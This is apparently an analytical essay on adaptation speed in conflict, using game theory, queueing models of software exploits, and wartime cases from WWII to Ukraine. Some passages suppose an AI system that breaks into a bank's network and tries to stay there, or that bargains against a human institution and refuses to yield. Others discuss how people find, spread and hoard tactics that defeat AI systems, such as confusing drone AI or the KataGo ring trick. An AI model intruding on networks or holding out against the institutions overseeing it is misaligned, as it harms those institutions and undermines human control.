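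A player can also gain by committing to a speed in advance. If the low-cost side announces that it will move slightly more often than every 20 days, and the high-cost side believes it, the high-cost side quits and the low-cost side nets almost 95% instead of 90%. Van Dijk and colleagues' results imply that a side can drive out its rival this way even if its own moves cost up to about 1.9 times as much as its rival's. A side whose moves cost much more than that can benefit by committing to go slowly. If the high-cost side in the example announced one move every 800 days, the low-cost side would slow to one every 40 days, and the high-cost side would net 1.25% instead of nothing.

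Good information can make up for a lack of speed. If one player moves on a fixed schedule and the other learns the timing, the second can move immediately after the first each time and hold the resource almost permanently, without being any faster. In *QFlip* (Oakley and Oprea, 2019), a learning program started with no knowledge of its opponent's strategy and found out when the opponent had last moved each time it made a move itself. It learned to move right after a periodic opponent, at the same rate. Institutions that inspect, audit or change passwords on a fixed calendar are exposed to such an opponent, and their remedy is to act at irregular intervals. If the chance of a move is the same at every moment, knowing when the last one happened doesn't help predict the next.

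### Hedging across strategies

A slow side can also protect itself by choosing its strategy unpredictably. The 97% figure for matching pennies depended on B showing the same face for 30 days while A needed only one day to respond. B could have hedged by mixing heads and tails.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied players who keep a running total of what each strategy would have earned so far. Each player then plays a random mixture that favours the strategies with higher totals, with a penalty that stops it from relying entirely on one. A player's regret is how much more per day it would have earned with the best fixed mixture in hindsight. They proved that after t days the regret is at most Ω/t whatever the opponent does, where Ω is a constant that depends on the penalty.

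This implies that if both sides learn this way, their average payoffs approach the value of the game even if one learns much faster, though the paper does not state this result. The value is the average payoff that a player can guarantee by mixing strategies correctly, and every zero-sum game with a finite list of strategies has one. The best mixture in hindsight must earn at least the value, so a player with little regret earns nearly that much or more. Neither side can therefore hold the other below its value for long.

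Learning slowly is still a disadvantage, but a limited one. If a day ahead counts as 1 and a day behind as 0, the value of matching pennies is one half. In one common form of the method, a player multiplies the odds on a strategy by about 2.7 for each day by which that strategy's total exceeds the other's. The constant is then 0.69, so the player can never fall more than 0.69 days short of an even split. A player who learns thirty times more slowly raises the odds by only about 3% for each day and can fall up to 21 days short. Over 1,000 days, that slow learner can expect to be ahead on at least 479 against any opponent, compared with about 32 for the slow side that held one strategy at a time.

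Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that when the equilibrium uses every strategy, as in matching pennies, the two players' mixtures almost always keep cycling back to near where they began. This is true even if the players use different penalties. A slower learner is mathematically the same as one with a larger penalty, so the result also covers players who learn at different speeds. In this setting, learning faster neither ends the cycle nor raises a player's average payoff in the long run.

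This protection works only if the opponent can't see which strategy was drawn and respond while it is still in use, because the guarantee covers only the mixture's average result. A government that chooses a policy by coin toss and must keep it for a year gains nothing from the toss, since a faster opponent has time to see the policy and respond. A tax authority that randomly selects thousands of returns for audit is well protected even if it revises its rules only once a year, because it applies the mixture every day across many cases.

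The more serious limit is that the learners in the proof have a fixed list of strategies and can see what each one would have earned. In an open-ended conflict, one side may invent a move that is not on the other's list, which can change the value of the game. Hedging then guarantees the slower side only the new value, which may be poor. So a lead in inventing strategies can bring a lasting gain, unlike a lead in choosing among known ones. Learning in discrete steps also weakens the bound, because in the worst case average regret then falls only as one over the square root of time.

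### When the slower side gains more

All these models treat the two sides mainly as opponents. In many relationships, there is also something both sides want to keep, and being slower can then be an advantage. *The Red King effect* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2003) models mutualism, a relationship between two species that benefits both, and finds that the species that evolves more slowly is likely to get the larger share of the benefits.

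Gokhale and Traulsen (2012) restate the game with numbers in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*. Two individuals, one from each species, each get a benefit of 2 if at least one of them is generous. If only one is generous, it gives up 1 and nets 1, while its selfish partner gets 2. If both are generous, each gives up 0.5 and nets 1.5. If neither is, both get nothing. Generosity therefore has a higher average payoff than selfishness as long as fewer than two-thirds of the other species are generous.

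Suppose both species start out mostly selfish, so that most encounters produce nothing. Selection then favours generosity in both, and the species that evolves faster becomes generous first. This removes the selection for generosity in the slower species, which can stay selfish and get the payoff of 2. If both had started out very generous, the faster species would have turned selfish first and got the higher payoff. But the range of starting points where both species are less than two-thirds generous is four times as large as the range where both are more than two-thirds generous. So when one species evolves eight times more slowly than the other, most starting points lead to an outcome that favours the slower species.

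Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in a book chapter also called *The Red King Effect*, explain this in terms of bargaining. A species that evolves slowly can't change its behavior quickly, which lets it commit to threats. Its partner can't outlast it, and so gives way first.

*Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations* (Frean and Abraham, 2004) gives an even starker example, using a model of a slow-evolving host and the fast-evolving microbes living inside it. Each side can help the other to any degree from 0 to 1, and full help costs the giver 1 and brings the receiver 4. If both helped fully, each would net 3. But the microbes adjust to whatever the host rewards, and they will help fully so long as each extra unit of help earns them slightly more than it costs. So the host needs to return only a little over a quarter of the help it gets, which leaves it with about 3.75 and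 the microbes with almost nothing. In simulations where the microbes went through 25 generations for each host generation, their average payoff stayed below a tenth of the host's.

However, the effect is fragile. Gokhale and Traulsen found that it reversed when encounters involved 20 players instead of two. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, showed that changing the rewards for cooperation or the number of partners on each side could switch the advantage from one side to the other. Veller and colleagues found that one side often had the advantage in the short run and the other in the long run. When mutations were rare, the long-run split depended on the strength of selection and the size of the populations, not on generation time or mutation rate. Evidence from nature is indirect. Rubin and Moreau (2016), in *Comparative genomics reveals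 convergent rates of evolution in ant–plant mutualisms*, compared three ant species that live in partnership with plants with four related species that do not, and found that the genomes of the plant-partnered ants had evolved faster. This doesn't support the Red King effect, but it doesn't refute it either, since a trait can benefit a species as a whole without being the one that selection favours within it.

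A conflict between an AI system and a human institution resembles bargaining when both would lose from a breakdown and the institution controls something the AI system needs. Suppose an AI system running a company needs a connection to the electricity grid, and the law on grid connections takes two years to change. The system can rewrite its plans in a day, so it will usually do better by complying than by waiting. Models of pure opposition fit better when an AI system has broken into a bank's network and is trying to stay there, because the bank has nothing it could offer or withhold in exchange for good behaviour.

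Frean and Abraham's model adds two conditions. First, the slow side must be able to reward or punish each partner for its own conduct. When the hosts could respond only to the average behaviour of their microbes, cooperation collapsed on both sides. Second, the fast side must have no better partner to move to. Frean and Abraham compare the microbes to employees, who can put up with poor working conditions or risk looking for another employer. Similarly, a country has less control over an AI system that a company can move to another country.

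The fast side in these models also yields whenever doing so benefits it immediately, because evolution cannot look ahead. A capable AI system might foresee that yielding now would leave it with a bad deal, and refuse. It can hold out despite being fast, whereas a slow institution cannot choose to be fast. But it would struggle to convince the other side that it will hold out, because a threat is less credible from a system that can change its policy overnight than from a legislature that will not meet again until the autumn.

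## When a counter-strategy is closed before it spreads

When a counter-strategy has to spread from person to person, the harm it does depends on how many people adopt it before the opponent fixes the weakness it exploits. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this race in software, where attackers learn to exploit a flaw while a defender tries to find and patch it.

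### Growth against repair

In the model, new flaws appear at random at an average rate γ. The defender discovers each one after a random time, 1/d on average, and adds it to a queue. It repairs flaws one at a time in order of discovery, at an average rate μ while it is busy.

The key property of the queue is its spare repair rate, s = μ − γ, which is the capacity left after keeping up with new flaws. A team that can repair 10 flaws a week and receives 8 has a spare rate of 2 a week. Each flaw then takes half a week on average to go from discovery to repair. Most of that time is waiting, since the repair itself takes only a tenth of a week.

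Attackers find the flaw independently at a rate λ₀, and each active attacker draws in others at a rate λ. An attacker exploits the flaw once, after an average time of 1/θ, then leaves. The number of active attackers therefore has a net growth rate of g = λ − θ.

Cosandal and colleagues ask how many times, on average, attackers exploit a flaw before the defender repairs it. The answer is finite only if net growth is slower than both discovery and spare repair:

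g < d and g < s

When both conditions hold, their formula for the average number of exploits per flaw can be rearranged as:

θλ₀ · [d² + ds + s² − g(d + s)] / [ds(d − g)(s − g)]

The denominator contains the defender's two margins, d − g and s − g. As either shrinks towards zero, the average rises steeply.

The slower defensive step matters most because of the flaws that stay open longest. The chance that a flaw is still open after a long time t falls roughly as e^(−mt), where m is the smaller of d and s, because such a flaw has usually been stuck at the slower step. The number of attackers on an open flaw grows as e^(gt). If g is larger than m, attackers multiply faster than long-lived flaws become rare, so the longest-lived flaws add the most to the average number of attackers. Speeding up the faster step shortens the life of a typical flaw but does not change m. Cosandal and colleagues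 prove that a defender who can move effort freely between the two steps does best by making d and s equal.

### Doubling the speed of both sides

In the main example, both sides have AI. Offensive AI multiplies the rates at which attackers find a flaw and draw in other attackers, and defensive AI multiplies the rates at which defenders discover and repair flaws. The rate at which new flaws appear (0.8) and the rate at which each attacker exploits a flaw (0.25) stay fixed.

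| | Baseline | Both multipliers doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Net growth in attackers | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare repair rate | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Average life of a flaw | 9 | 2.8 |
| Average exploits per flaw | 34 | infinite |

The defender closes flaws more than three times as fast after the doubling, yet the average number of exploits goes from 34 to infinity, because growth has overtaken discovery. An infinite average doesn't mean that attackers exploit any flaw infinitely often, or even that a typical flaw gets worse. The model's formulas give the expected number of exploits for flaws that stay open for different lengths of time:

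| Life of the flaw | Baseline | Both multipliers doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4 | 0.8 |
| Only 1 in 1,000 lasts longer | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Only 1 in 1,000,000 lasts longer | 460,000 | 4.8 million |

Most flaws do less harm after the doubling. But in the bottom row, a flaw a thousand times rarer than the one above it does about two thousand times as much harm, compared with about two hundred times in the baseline. In the doubled case this pattern continues without end, which makes the average number of exploits per flaw infinite. A running average would look low for long periods, jump when an unusually long-lived flaw turned up, and never settle. In practice, the number of attackers and targets would limit the harm, so the infinite average is a warning about rare disasters.

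The result also depends on what the example holds fixed. Net growth almost quadruples if attackers draw in others twice as fast but each still takes as long to exploit the flaw and leave. If they also exploited the flaw and left twice as fast, growth would only double, to 0.30, and the same formula would give an average of about 6.6 exploits per flaw, well below the baseline of 34. If every rate doubled, including the rate of new flaws, the average would stay at 34, but flaws would appear twice as often. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, found the same thing in a simpler queue, where multiplying all the rates by four left the distribution of open flaws unchanged but raised successful exploits from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time.

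The defender in the doubled example is also close to safety. It needs discovery to be slightly more than 2.2 times as fast, and the example only doubles it. It could instead move some effort to discovery from repair, which has capacity to spare. If the same total capacity is divided so that discovery and spare repair both run at 0.85, the average falls from infinity to about 4. This optimistically assumes that engineers who write patches would be equally good at searching, but a defender that speeds up everything equally may still be wasting much of the gain.

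An older model gives a more hopeful answer for the long run. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) suppose that a system has a fixed number of flaws and both sides search for them at random. The attacker can use any flaw it finds and the defender misses. With 10 flaws and equal effort, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws when each side finds 2, 2.5 when each finds 5, and none when each finds all 10. Equal acceleration therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. The defender's later advantage depends on the flaws running out. In Cosandal and colleagues' model, new flaws keep arriving, which is closer to the position of an AI system whose every repair may create a new weakness.

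### Humans against an AI system's weaknesses

The same model can apply when an AI system is the defender and people find and share its weaknesses. Discovery then means noticing that a human tactic is working and finding out why, and repair means changing the system so the tactic fails.

Suppose soldiers find a way to confuse an AI system that controls drones. Each unit that knows the method trains another unit every 10 days on average, and stops using and teaching it after 50 days. Net growth is 1/10 − 1/50 = 0.08 per day. The AI system can repair a known weakness in a day, so its spare repair rate is 1 per day. But it takes 20 days on average to notice the method, so its discovery rate is only 0.05 per day. The method spreads faster than the system discovers it, and cutting the repair time from a day to an hour would not help. Cutting the average time to notice from 20 days to 10 would raise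 the discovery rate to 0.10 per day, which is above the growth rate. In an army of 300 units, the number of users can't grow forever, so failing the condition here means that the method has a real chance of reaching every unit that could use it.

Secrecy, training and differences in equipment would slow the spread of tactics on the human side. Publishing a tactic is the quickest way to spread it, but the AI system's operators can read the publication too. Sharing it only with trusted people makes discovery less likely but slows the spread. A tactic that takes months of practice also spreads slowly, even when everyone has heard of it. Kellin Pelrine could learn the ring trick against KataGo from game records, but he was already a strong amateur Go player. If each police force or hospital uses different software, each may also have to partly reinvent a method that worked elsewhere.

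The AI system's worst delay may be in noticing that it is losing. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, escaped detection for 17 months. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) describes how it made some centrifuges speed up in short bursts, which damaged them without destroying them at once, while the control panel showed nothing unusual. When Iran later attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco, the malware spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Software could have repaired either problem quickly once somebody knew about it. People who wanted a counter-strategy to spread would therefore prefer one whose effects looked like wear or bad luck, even if each use gained less.

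### What happens if the assumptions change

Cosandal and colleagues assume that the defender discovers a flaw at the same rate however many attackers are using it. *CyGym* (2025), a game model of computer security, instead assumes that the defender learns of a secret exploit as soon as an attacker uses it. The truth probably lies in between. If each use has a 1 in 20 chance of alerting the defender, attackers can expect only about 20 uses before it knows, however fast the flaw becomes popular. Discovery then no longer limits the defender, and only spare repair has to outpace growth. In the doubled example it does, at 1.20 against 0.55, so the average would be finite after all. This favors an AI system that monitors its own results well, and makes hidden losses more important for people opposing one.

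The assumption of constant rates errs in the other direction. Yun and colleagues examined 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects and found that patching times had a heavy tail, with very long delays much more common than a constant rate would produce. The chance that a flaw stayed open past a time t fell roughly as a power of t, and exponential growth at any positive rate eventually outpaces such a decline. With these patching times, fixing typical flaws faster would not keep the average finite as long as attackers kept multiplying. The defender would have to eliminate the rare long delays. An AI system might have fewer very long delays than volunteer programmers do, but some of its weaknesses could still be hard to fix. KataGo's developers had only partial success when they retrained it against the ring trick.

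In Cosandal and colleagues' second model, attackers instead lose interest over time. After one attacker discovers the flaw, the rate at which each active attacker draws in others falls as λe^(−βt), where t is the time since the discovery and β is how quickly interest fades. Once this rate drops below θ, attackers leave faster than they arrive. The average number of exploits therefore cannot exceed e^(λ/β), even if the defender never repairs the flaw.

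That ceiling can still be high. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, values the researchers use in one simulation, it is about 148. Doubling λ squares the ceiling, to about 22,000. Fading interest therefore removes the sharp threshold but leaves the outcome very sensitive to how fast a counter spreads early on. Human interest in a working counter also may not fade. Criminals may move on to an easier target, but soldiers whose lives depend on a tactic have a strong reason to keep teaching it.

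Both versions also assume that each attacker leaves after one success. Oddly, this means that when attackers draw in others quickly enough, exploiting the flaw faster can reduce the total, because they leave before drawing in many more. The paper's simulations show the same effect. People who find a tactic that works would more often repeat it. If attackers in the baseline stayed until the repair, net growth would be 0.40 and the average would already be infinite. A method can also spread through copies of a machine, with no new people recruited. Cosandal and colleagues mention a 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a print-management program, in which one attacker used hundreds of AI agents and compromised at least 440 exposed installations in 48 countries.

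### Too many counters at once

In the model, flaws arrive independently, but a determined opponent can send them in bursts. In the baseline, the defender receives 0.80 new flaws per unit of time and can repair 1.00. If arrivals rise to 0.85, the spare repair rate falls to 0.15, which equals the net growth rate, and the average becomes infinite. An increase of about 6% in new counters is therefore enough, even if none of them spreads faster. People facing an AI system could gain by inventing many mediocre counters, or even by staging false ones that take up its attention. The model also leaves out the possibility that one repair closes a whole family of related weaknesses, which would help the AI system.

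Finding weaknesses faster can also cause an overload. In Cosandal and colleagues' model, every flaw eventually reaches the queue, so faster discovery adds no work in the long run. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) covers the period when AI tools uncover many old flaws at once. Its model adds the work of sorting findings, and urgent flaws wait behind trivial ones once findings exceed the capacity to check them.

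Something like this may have happened in 2026, when Anthropic used its model Mythos Preview to search other people's software for flaws. Anthropic's dashboard for 22 May, quoted by Openwall (2026), listed 1,596 flaws disclosed to open-source projects, of which 97 were known to be patched. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the gap strange and objected that Anthropic had not released the details.

 

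VulnCheck, a security company, counted 202 fixed findings after five months, and more that were duplicates or that Anthropic had withdrawn. Checking false findings also takes time, so a raw count of discoveries is a poor measure of how much safer anyone is.

A defender short of repair capacity can try to contain the damage. Faghani simulated 260 connected systems in which an attacker who compromises one can move on to others. Weakening the links between systems by 60% left his measure of overall risk at 0.83, while doubling repair capacity brought it to 0.66 and doing both brought it to 0.62. The paper's abstract suggests that separating systems can work better than faster repair in networks built around hubs, but these figures come from such a network and show a larger reduction in risk from added repair capacity.

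### Keeping a counter for later

People who find a counter don't have to share or use it straight away. Hoarding gives up early gains, but it also denies the opponent the evidence that use would provide. Axelrod and Iliev model the choice for someone who holds a secret way into an opponent's computers. Two probabilities matter. Persistence (P) is the chance that the method will still work next year if its owner leaves it alone, and stealth (S) is the chance that it will still work if the owner uses it now. The owner knows what is at stake this year but not what will be at stake later, and so picks a threshold and acts only when the stakes reach it. The value of the method is then:

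V = pG / [1 − wP + pw(P − S)]

Here p is the chance that a year's stakes reach the threshold, G is the average gain in such years, and w is the value today of a gain of 1 next year.

In their example, a die roll sets each year's stakes from 1 to 6, w is 0.9, and using the method halves its chance of surviving. If persistence is 100%, the owner should wait for stakes of at least 4. At 80% the best threshold is 3, and at 30% the owner should use the method at once, whatever the stakes. High stealth also favours early use, because the owner can probably use the method again. Waiting is better when very large stakes are possible but rare.

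If an AI system constantly searched itself for weaknesses, every counter that people were holding back would be less likely to work later. They would have to use their counters sooner and for smaller gains, so the system would benefit even before it found most of them. Axelrod and Iliev's evidence, which predates such tools, suggests that holding flaws back used to be fairly safe. Over three years, other people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the hundreds of flaws found in two web browsers.

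Hoarding also means that a counter doesn't have to spread faster than the AI system can repair the weakness, because it spreads before its first use, when there are no losses to notice. If 500 units learn a counter in secret and all use it on the same day, it has been used 500 times even if the AI system repairs the weakness overnight. This is a serious gap in the argument that fast repair stops counters from accumulating, although all 500 units would have to keep the secret, and each additional person who knows it makes a leak more likely.

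The gain from such a release may be brief. Axelrod and Iliev describe how China, which then controlled 97% of the world's rare earth exports, halted those exports in September 2010 during a dispute over a fishing captain detained by Japan. Japan freed him within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited for a more important dispute. A counter that works only once can still be worth using if the gain is permanent.

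Humans are also divided into rival groups that don't share everything they discover. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* uses two game models to study states that can either report software flaws, which protects everyone, or keep them secret to attack others. In both models, at least one state has an incentive to choose attack over securing its own systems. Rival governments that depended on the same AI system would face a similar temptation. One that discovered how to defeat the system might keep the method secret to use against the others, and people elsewhere would have to find it for themselves.

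## Measure and countermeasure in war

During the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held back the same radar countermeasure, bundles of metal strips that aircraft could drop to fill the enemy's screens with false echoes. The British called it Window. In a 1947 lecture reprinted in the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*, R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence for the British Air Staff, recalled learning in December 1942 that the Germans knew about Window but were afraid to use it. Britain hesitated too, partly because its own night fighters relied on radar.

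### The radio war of 1940–45

The RAF first dropped Window over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. Jack Furner, then a bomber navigator, gives the losses in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003). Some percentages are ranges because he gives the size of each Hamburg force as 700 to 800 aircraft.

| Raid | Aircraft lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Typical raid before Window | | about 5% |
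| Hamburg, 24–25 July | 12 | 1.5% |
| Hamburg, 27–28 July | 17 | 2.1–2.4% |
| Hamburg, 29–30 July | 27 | 3.4–3.9% |
| Peenemünde, 17 August | 40 | 6.7% |

German radar operators learned to use speed to distinguish aircraft from the drifting foil strips that British bombers dropped to confuse radar, and controllers gave the night fighters more freedom to hunt. These changes took less than four weeks. Bomber losses were about 6% over Peenemünde and again over Berlin that winter, though the comparison is rough because the targets differed. By this measure Germany adapted quickly, but Bomber Command kept flying despite losing about 4,000 aircrew in the Berlin raids, and Germany lost the war.

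It is easier to date a countermeasure than to show that it worked. In 1940 German bombers found British cities at night by following radio beams. According to the NSA's *Beams from Germany*, British listeners intercepted a message mentioning the first system, Knickebein, on 5 June, and a search aircraft found the beams on 21 June. Jones says that enough jammers were ready when large-scale night raids began in late August. A more precise system, X-Gerät, guided the aircraft that marked Coventry on 14 November, when the British jammer was sending the wrong tone. Jones dates the effective countermeasure to January 1941. An anonymous informant had described the principle of a third system, Y-Gerät, in 1939, so the British were able to jam it the first time the Germans relied on it to mark targets.

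By Jones's account, the British countered each new German measure within about two months, and sometimes before it was used. Alfred Price, a historian of electronic warfare, disputes much of this in the same journal. X-Gerät operators told him they had never heard the British signal. The Germans had transmitted decoy beams and switched on the real ones only minutes before the bombers arrived. In the German raid reports, Price found just four occasions when jamming worked. He thinks later raids did less damage because few of them had Coventry's combination of a full moon, old timber buildings and weak gun defences.

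Knickebein crews could also usually hear their beams through the jamming, but the jamming showed them that the British had found the beams, and most crews refused to fly along them over Britain for fear of night fighters. An official despatch in The Gazette credited the jamming unit, No. 80 Wing, with deflecting a great number of bombers, which may be true even if the jamming seldom worked as designed. The campaign ended because Hitler sent most of the bombers east for the invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, not because either side adapted faster.

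### Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan

Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, tried to infer adaptation from its results. They used public records of coalition soldiers killed in Afghanistan from 2001 and in Iraq from 2003, in both cases until the summer of 2010. They defined a fatal day in a province as one on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier there. They then fitted a curve to the intervals between fatal days:

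τ_n = τ_1 · n^(−b)

Here τ_n is the nth interval, in days. Fatal days become more frequent if b is positive and rarer if it is negative. Researchers use the same curve to describe how factories and surgical teams speed up with practice.

The Afghan provinces differed greatly in their geography, their tribes and the number of deaths, yet their values of b and τ_1 lay close to a straight line:

b = 0.91 · log10(τ_1) − 1.25

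In a province where τ_1 is 100 days, log10(τ_1) is 2 and b is about 0.57, so the tenth interval is 100 × 10^(−0.57), or about 27 days. Provinces where attacks were rare at first tended to become violent faster than provinces where they were frequent from the start.

Johnson and colleagues explain the curve as a race in which the insurgents' lead, R, grows when they find something new and shrinks when the military counters it. They assume that fatal days become more frequent in proportion to R. If R rises or falls by one step at random after each fatal day, its typical size after n fatal days is the square root of n, which gives b = 0.5. If the military never counters the insurgents' advances, R grows at every step and b is 1. If it counters each one almost at once, R and b both stay near zero. On this reading, the insurgents adapted faster wherever b was clearly positive, which fits the biologists'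 idea that the faster-evolving side has the advantage.

However, nobody observed R or measured how long either side took to respond to a new tactic. The argument depends entirely on the intervals, which several other factors could have affected.

One problem is the choice of provinces. About half had too few fatal days to fit a curve, including nine of the 18 in Iraq. Johnson and colleagues count these as places where the military was ahead, which fits a random race, since each side should be ahead in about half of such races. But a province may also have had few deaths because few coalition soldiers went there. Leaving out quiet provinces also tends to raise the remaining values of b, because a province where attacks became rarer is less likely to have enough fatal days for a curve.

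Troop numbers changed too, and more soldiers on the roads gave insurgents more targets. Johnson and colleagues compared the dates of troop increases, elections, major battles and other national events with the fatal days, and found very different patterns. They add that attacks in Iraq became less frequent while troop numbers were rising. This shows that more troops need not mean more deaths, but it does not rule out an effect of exposure in Afghanistan. To settle that, researchers would need counts of the soldiers in each province over time.

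The straight line itself may owe a lot to arithmetic. The values of τ_1 in the plot come from the fitted curves, not from the first interval that anyone recorded. When researchers fit a line by least squares, the line passes through the average point of the data. For each province, this means:

b = (log10(τ_1) − L) / M

L is the average of log10(τ_n) and M is the average of log10(n). If all provinces had the same number of intervals and the same L, b and log10(τ_1) would lie exactly on a straight line, even if the intervals were pure noise. With 31 intervals in each province, its slope would be 0.91, the same as the published figure. The slope would be 1.5 with 10 intervals and 0.6 with 100.

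Real provinces differed in their number of intervals and in L, so this doesn't prove that the published line is an artefact. But fitted slopes and starting values can be correlated even when the places they describe have no connection, so Johnson and colleagues are wrong to argue that independent provinces would scatter randomly across the plot. The line is therefore poor evidence for their suggestion that insurgents copied tactics from one province or country to another, though they also cite news reports of fighters moving between Iraq and Afghanistan.

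They tested the line as a forecast by leaving out one province, fitting the line to the others, and predicting the omitted province's fatal days from its first observed interval alone. The forecasts for Kandahar, Kabul and Farah followed events fairly well, in Kandahar over about three years. But the line predicts a twelfth interval of 23 or 24 days whether the first is 10 days or 100, so a forecaster who guessed a typical interval would have been about as accurate at that point.

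Attacks in many Afghan provinces probably became more frequent, since pure noise would have scattered b around zero and most of the fitted values were well above it. The insurgents may well have learned faster than the coalition, but the curve can't separate learning from growing numbers of fighters or targets.

In Iraq, the intervals in individual provinces stopped shrinking and began to grow around the time of the American troop surge of 2007, and b became negative when Johnson and colleagues restarted the count from the turning point. They located that point by finding where the running average of the intervals was lowest, which makes some contrast between before and after almost inevitable. If the reversal was real, the insurgents' lead, which had grown for years, was not permanent, and on Johnson and colleagues' theory the military had begun to make advances of its own. But the military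 had also brought in more soldiers, so the case doesn't show whether better adaptation or greater force reversed the trend.

*Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (Garcia-Bernardo, Dodds and Johnson, 2014) found similar curves for drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, where the attacker was the stronger side and adaptation by the opponent was an unlikely cause. The value of b was strongly positive at first and strongly negative later. The targets had no air defences, so the researchers attributed the change to limits on the attacker, such as political opposition and the closure of a drone base in 2011. They also note that militants used vehicles less after strikes on vehicles peaked, which could have limited the deaths per strike. But if b can rise and fall because of one side's budget and politics, a rise in b elsewhere doesn't establish that one side was out-adapting the other.

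### Response times in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers better evidence because observers can date many new weapons and their countermeasures. Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the American research organisation CNA, estimated that the two sides were producing new drones and new defences in cycles of two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko thought a few months was typical and a few weeks possible. The think tank CEPA reports both estimates. Phachulia (2026) writes in *Innovation Under Fire* that development that would normally take years takes weeks or even days. An interview study from the Australian Army Research Centre, covering 2024 to mid-2026, also finds that the cycles have sped up, though all the military practitioners interviewed were Ukrainian.

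Some of the most important exchanges took much longer. Jamming had become a standard defence against small drones, which depended on a radio link to their operators. Russia responded by guiding drones through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind them, leaving no radio signal to jam. The Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* dates the first large-scale use of these drones to August 2024, in the part of Russia's Kursk region that Ukraine had just seized. Ukrainian troops there depended on a single supply road, which Russia watched constantly with drones. Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, an unprecedented ratio, and withdrew in March 2025.

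Ukraine was producing its own fibre-optic drones in quantity by mid-2025, roughly ten months after the Russian ones appeared at scale. That was quick for a new class of weapon, but too late to help its forces in Kursk. The drones were not the only cause of the Ukrainian retreat there, since an army with several supply roads would have been harder to cut off. But Russia adapted faster and used its temporary lead to retake territory before Ukraine caught up.

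Copying fibre-optic drones also did little to stop them. Forsal.pl's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym* describes a Ukrainian gun turret that finds and tracks incoming drones by itself, so a human operator only has to press a button to approve the shot. The turret can destroy fibre-optic drones, but more than a year after the fighting in Kursk began, only a little over ten units had it, and Russia had extended the range of its fibre-optic drones to 50 kilometres.

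These cases fit the estimates of a few weeks once we account for what each one measures. An engineer can produce a new version of a drone in two weeks, but response time, as defined earlier, runs until an effective answer is in use across the whole side. For fibre-optic drones, distribution took most of that time. In September 2026, two years after they appeared in Kursk, they made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). Russia was also slow to spread its own invention. The Atlantic Council found that a disproportionate share of Russian fibre-optic attacks up to September 2025 took place around Kursk, a small part of the front, though Russian commanders may have concentrated the drones there because the single road made it the best place to use them.

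The two sides also spread new methods differently. Ukraine relied on many small firms, and within months it had approved more than 80 domestic fibre-optic designs. Having many designs makes it more likely that one will suit a new problem, but it may complicate training and repair. Russia has been better at mass-producing a smaller number of designs. It now makes its own versions of the Iranian Shahed-131 and Shahed-136 attack drones, called the Geran-1 and Geran-2, and *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) attributes the growth in Russian drone attacks largely to these two models. Mass production did not prevent Russia from adapting, since it also changed how it used these drones to avoid Ukrainian defences.

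### Invention against mass production

The clearest contest between invention and mass production began in the summer of 2026. Ukraine had learned to stop about 90% of the propeller-driven Shaheds, which fly at less than 200 km/h. Russia then turned to jet-powered ones that can fly more than twice as fast. Outlook India's *Russia’s Jet-Powered Drones Surge, Exposing Ukraine’s Air-Defence Gap*, citing Reuters, reports about 450 launches of these faster drones in June and 2,850 in August. When Ukraine tested new interceptor drones in July, several became hard to control at speeds sometimes above 400 km/h, and others crashed. Maksym Zhorin, deputy commander of Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, complained that "we don't even know what to do about them".

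*How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) cites Ukrainian military figures showing that Ukraine stopped 50–60% of Russia's jet-powered drones in the summer, 66% in October and 77.4% in the last full week of November. Muchitsch concludes that Ukrainian engineers had eroded much of the new drone's advantage by the time Russian factories had greatly expanded production.

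That is true of the rate, but what reaches a city depends on the number of launches as well:

drones getting through = launches × (1 − interception rate)

| Period in 2026 | Launches per month | Interception rate | Getting through per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 450 | 50–60% | 180–225 |
| August | 2,850 | 50–60% | 1,140–1,425 |
| 22–28 November, scaled to 30 days | 4,800 | 77.4% | 1,100 |

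Ukraine cut the share of drones getting through by about half, but Russia increased launches more than tenfold, so about five times as many got through in late November as in June. Ukraine would have had to stop about 96% of the drones launched to return to the June number. These figures are rough because they come from one side, the June and August counts cover all drones flying between 240 and 500 km/h, and one week may not be typical of a month. But the errors would have to be very large to reverse the result. Ukraine's faster response still prevented much damage, because about twice as many drones would have got through in that November week at the summer's interception rates.

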